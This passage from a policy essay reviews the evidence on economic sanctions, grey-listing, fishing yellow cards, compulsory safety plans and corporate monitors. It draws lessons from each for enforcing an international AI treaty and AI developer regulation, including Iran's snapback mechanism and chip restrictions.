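The political scientist Robert Pape disputed most of these successes. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed an earlier version of the dataset, which listed 115 cases, 40 of them as successes. He concluded that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the 40. In eight more he found no evidence that the target had given in, six were not economic sanctions as he defined them, and three were unclear. That left five successes, or 4% of the 115 cases.

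Much of the disagreement is about which question to ask. Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions helped, while Pape asked whether they could succeed without force. In *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, looked separately at cases in which governments used sanctions alone. These sanctions succeeded in 56% of cases with modest demands and 29% of cases seeking regime change, so the higher success rate for modest demands does not depend on military help. Her figures do not resolve Pape's complaint that some of the targets never conceded anything.

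An AI treaty would combine sanctions with inspections and diplomacy, so Hufbauer's question, whether sanctions contributed to a success, is usually more useful than Pape's, whether they succeeded alone. Pape's finding that they rarely do matters most for the MIRI draft, which would have members try trade restrictions before sabotage or military attack. If Pape is right, the restrictions would rarely make an attack unnecessary.

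More recent data do not settle the argument. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues published in 2020, covers 729 sanctions from 1950 to 2016 and records the aim of each, such as changing a policy or destabilising a government. Its ratings of success rely heavily on official statements, and governments that impose sanctions have a reason to say they worked.

### Coercing, constraining and signalling

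Sanctions can also be useful when the target never gives in. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, examined 63 episodes of UN sanctions since 1991. All were "targeted", meaning that they applied to particular people, organisations, goods or industries and not to a whole economy. Biersteker (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, reports how often the group judged them effective for three purposes:

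- **Coercing** the target to change its behaviour: 10%
- **Constraining** the target by raising its costs or denying it resources: 27%
- **Signalling** that the target had violated an international norm: 27%

Security Council sanctions meant to stop an armed conflict coerced the target in about 15% of episodes. Sanctions meant to restore democracy (about six episodes) or to make a post-war government do things such as reform its army (about ten) never coerced the target. These are the closest UN equivalents to penalising a state for how it governs, so the result is discouraging, but the number of episodes is small. Sanctions to support democracy did send an effective signal in two-thirds of cases.

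Counter-terrorism sanctions constrained their targets in two-thirds of episodes. After 2001, for example, al-Qaida could hardly move money through ordinary banks, even though it had not agreed to any restrictions. Withholding chips from an AI developer would likewise deny it something it needs, and a sanctions regime could do this without persuading the developer or its government that the rule was fair. However, China's government is trying hard to make its own chips, which a Chinese laboratory could use, whereas al-Qaida had no government to build it a new banking system.

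Targeted sanctions also had side effects. Corruption and crime increased in 69% of episodes, often because smuggling became profitable, and authoritarian rule grew stronger in 54%. A ban on chip sales would also make smuggling chips profitable.

The consortium found no effect of any kind in the seven episodes that aimed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. All seven concerned Iran or North Korea.

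### Iran

Iran is the best precedent for enforcing a numerical limit. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5% uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90%. From 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching altogether and imposed sanctions when it refused. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000 by late 2013.

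In 2015 Iran and six major powers settled on a smaller demand. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, could keep at most 300 kg of the enriched gas, and could not enrich any at its underground plant at Fordow (Arms Control Association, *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2021). In return, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. Inspectors could check the limits with scales and samples, and they repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main ones.

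Whether the Iranian sanctions count as a success depends on when they are assessed. In 2014 Hufbauer graded them "a marginal failure". Six months before the nuclear deal, Biersteker judged the UN's part in them ineffective, though he noted that many people credited the promise of suspending sanctions with bringing Iran to negotiate. A researcher scoring the case in 2016 would have recorded a clear success.

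The United States left the deal in May 2018, although Iran was still complying. It restored its own sanctions and demanded much more, including limits on missiles and an end to Iranian support for armed groups abroad. Iran began exceeding the enrichment limits the following year. The agreement failed because complying no longer brought Iran the promised relief, not because its rules were vague or hard to check.

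Under the deal's snapback mechanism, any of the original parties could start a 30-day countdown, after which the old UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition*. Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* notes that the old resolutions also ban all enrichment, so their return restored the legal demand Iran had rejected in 2006.

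An AI treaty could usefully copy snapback, the mechanism for automatically restoring sanctions on Iran. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, but neither could block a penalty that returned automatically. Snapback would not guarantee enforcement, since Russia and China denied that the Iranian sanctions had legally returned.

By then the United States and Israel had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. Its 440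 kg of highly enriched uranium could make up to 11 weapons if enriched further, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026).

A second war began on 28 February 2026 and lasted until a ceasefire in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. The negotiators missed their August deadline for a final agreement. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reported that in early December Iran's foreign minister said diplomacy was still possible, but the United States first had to earn Iran's trust by meeting seven demands or taking smaller steps towards them.

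The 2025 strikes, which Scher and colleagues treat as a precedent, destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors knowing much less about the rest. Losing track of what remains would be worse with AI, because a copy of a model is far easier to hide than 440 kg of uranium.

### Grey-listing

Finance has more evidence on penalties for weak supervision than any other field. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, measured what happens to the money crossing a country's borders when the Financial Action Task Force puts that country on its grey list. The study used quarterly data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list.

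Some banks pull back before a listing because they can see it coming, so comparing flows before and after would miss part of the effect. To account for this, Lagarda and Verastegui compared flows in the quarters around a listing with an estimate of what they would have been without it, allowing for many other economic influences. They also looked for a sudden drop when the listing was published.

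Inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP under the first method. A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or about $25 billion a quarter, would lose $325 million to $650 million each quarter. Under the second method, the drop was 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at publication. When countries left the list, they recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because banks rebuild relationships more slowly than they end them.

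Other estimates vary widely. U4 cites an IMF study that found inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP, and another study that found no fall in Uganda, Ethiopia or Tunisia. The new study benefits from quarterly data and better separates the listing's effect from other factors, but it covers only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have moved through cash-transfer businesses or cryptocurrency.

Listing also changes laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime in line with the Task Force's standards sooner than unlisted countries did. Morse argued that pressure from banks and investors was an important reason. According to U4, the Task Force had publicly listed 98 countries and territories by June 2023, and 72 of them had since made the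 required reforms.

Seventy-two out of 98 cannot fairly be compared with the much lower success rates for ordinary sanctions. The Task Force decides for itself whether a country has reformed, and passing a law is easier than making it work. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not show whether grey-listing reduces money laundering. An AI body that listed countries could probably get many of them to pass an AI law, but the evidence does not show that this would make their laboratories safer.

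### The EU's fishing warnings

The European Union has a similar system for fish, with a more direct penalty. Since 2010 it has accepted most imported sea fish only if the country whose flag the boat flies certifies that the catch was legal. A government that controls its fleet badly can get a formal warning, known as a yellow card. If it does not improve, it gets a red card, and the EU bans fish caught by its boats. Most of those boats belong to private companies, so the ban penalizes states for failing to supervise firms.

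Some governments responded quickly. The EU gave South Korea a yellow card in 2013 and withdrew it in 2015, after the country tightened its law on distant-water fishing and tracked its vessels more closely. Thailand, a much larger seafood exporter, received a yellow card in 2015. It rewrote its fisheries law, put tracking devices on its larger boats and set up inspection centres in its ports, and the EU lifted the card in 2019. In 2024 Thai legislators backed a bill that would loosen some of the new rules, which suggests that the reforms depended partly on the threat of sanctions.

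Other cases are less encouraging. The EU banned fish from Cambodian boats in 2014, and the ban was still in force more than a decade later. Cambodia had little to lose because its fish sales to the EU were small. China has the world's largest distant-water fleet and has long faced complaints about illegal fishing, but by 2025 the EU had never given it even a yellow card.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from individual countries. Illegal catches go unreported, so nobody has a reliable count of them before and after a warning. The reforms did happen, but estimates of their effect on fish stocks are mostly guesses.

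### Compulsory safety plans

The evidence on firms is better because there are more firms to compare. Bennear used data on roughly 31,000 American factories and found that the benefits of pollution-prevention plans faded with time. A study of workplace safety is even more relevant to AI because it separates having a plan from carrying it out.

Since 1991 California has required almost every employer to have a written injury prevention programme. In *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012), John Mendeloff and colleagues at the research organisation RAND looked at firms' injury rates after inspectors penalised them under this rule. Most of the firms had failed to write a programme. Those firms paid an average fine of about $150, and their injury rates did not improve.

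In about 5% of inspections, officials looked further and found that an employer had failed to do something specific, such as train its workers or investigate accidents. Injuries at those firms fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Some of the fall may have been luck, because inspectors often visit after an unusually bad year, when injuries would be likely to fall anyway. But injuries did not fall at the firms without a written programme, where the same luck should have applied.

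This is a strong argument against an AI law that mainly checks paperwork. Fining Firm B for having no monitoring plan would probably get it to write one, while fining a firm because nobody opened 4,000 serious alerts is more likely to get someone to open them. California's attorney general should therefore concentrate on developers that ignore their own frameworks.

### Corporate monitors

American prosecutors often let a large company avoid a conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement. They file charges but drop them after a few years if the company pays a penalty, reforms itself and commits no further offenses. Sometimes the company must also pay for an independent monitor to check the reforms from inside. These agreements are the closest existing equivalent to a sanction that forces a firm to change its governance, and prosecutors use them with companies as rich as the leading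 AI developers.

There is little good evidence that using sanctions to reform a company's governance works. In *Corporate Crime* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office found that the Justice Department had no measures to show whether its deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements reduced crime. The law professor Brandon Garrett collected 255 such agreements from 2001 to 2012 for *Too Big to Jail* (2014) and found that only about a quarter required a monitor.

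In 2021 the deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled before. This figure is weak evidence about how well settlements deter companies, because a bank with 200,000 employees has many more chances to break the law than a small firm, and nobody knows how often the same companies would have offended without the settlements. Prosecutors also require monitors at the companies they trust least, so simply comparing companies with and without monitors would probably make monitors look less effective than they are.

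The HSBC case shows why it is difficult to research what sanctions achieve. In 2012 the bank admitted that its weak controls had let Mexican drug cartels launder money, agreed to pay $1.9 billion and accepted a monitor for five years. Prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2017. By then an appeals court had ruled that the public had no right to read the monitor's report, so outsiders could not judge how much the bank had improved.

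An AI regulator could avoid this by choosing a few measurements before a monitor starts work, such as the share of planted attacks that the firm's own staff catch. The monitor could publish the results at the beginning and end of its term without revealing how the attacks worked.

### Threats that work and targets that resist

All the figures on state sanctions leave out the most effective threats, because those threats work before any sanction is imposed. Hufbauer notes that threats alone dissuaded South Korea and Taiwan from pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s and reversed a coup in Paraguay in 1996.

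Counting only the sanctions that were imposed can understate what a sanctions policy achieved, because some governments comply when threatened. Suppose 100 governments are threatened with sanctions. Sixty comply at that point, and sanctions later persuade eight of the other 40. The success rate counting only imposed sanctions is 20%, but the policy worked on 68 governments. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner found that threats tended to gain more concessions than sanctions did in American disputes over trade, labour and environmental rules. The TIES dataset, which covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, includes threats so that these early successes are counted. It cannot include threats made in private, though, and governments have good reason to keep quiet about threats that failed.

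A clear limit probably makes it easier for a government to give in before sanctions are imposed, because its leaders can see exactly what would satisfy the other side. If so, statistics on imposed sanctions understate how well act-based rules work, since they leave out these cases. None of these datasets provides a direct test of whether clear limits have this effect.

The second problem is that governments tend to make modest demands of friends, such as releasing a prisoner, and ambitious demands of adversaries, such as changing their leaders. Sanctions for regime change may therefore fail more often partly because adversaries resist any demand, which would also explain why modest demands did no better against them. Biersteker similarly points out that the UN uses sanctions in some of the most intractable conflicts. A 10% success rate in those conflicts does not imply the same rate elsewhere.

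A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing at random whom to inspect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces.

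There are too few leading AI developers for that kind of experiment. But an AI regulator could randomly choose which teams or weeks of records to audit within each firm, and see whether monitoring improved more in the audited teams. The firm's managers might respond by improving monitoring in every team, which the regulator would welcome even though it would spoil the comparison.

### Sanctions against the United States and China

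The success rates for states are all a poor guide to how sanctions on the United States or China would work. In the great majority of Hufbauer's cases, the target was much smaller than the country or coalition imposing the sanctions. When the United States acted alone between 1970 and 2014, it succeeded in only 11 of 54 episodes, or 20%, and most of those targets were far weaker than China. Grey-listing mainly reduces flows to emerging and developing economies, and the EU has been reluctant to use its fishing cards on China. A published rating might embarrass either government, but there is no evidence that it would change how they supervise their laboratories.

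The evidence that sanctions can constrain a target applies better to AI development. Pape excluded attempts to deny an adversary specific critical goods, which he called strategic embargoes, so his 4% figure does not apply to chip restrictions. Losing access to computing can delay a developer that has no intention of changing its policies, as Z.AI and Moonshot have found. The history of UN sanctions does not show how long chip restrictions will keep working.

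Firms are also easier to coerce than governments. Pape thinks states resist sanctions because of nationalism, because modern governments are good at finding substitutes, and because rulers can shift the harm onto people without power. A company can find substitutes too, but its shareholders are unlikely to accept years of losses out of patriotism. In a reply to Hufbauer, the sanctions researcher Eric Lorber described how the US Treasury made European and Asian companies choose between access to American financial markets and business in Iran. Many left Iran, though their own governments objected to the pressure.

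An AI developer that needs foreign chips and customers would face a similar choice. It would be much less vulnerable if its government considered it essential to national defence and was willing to supply both.
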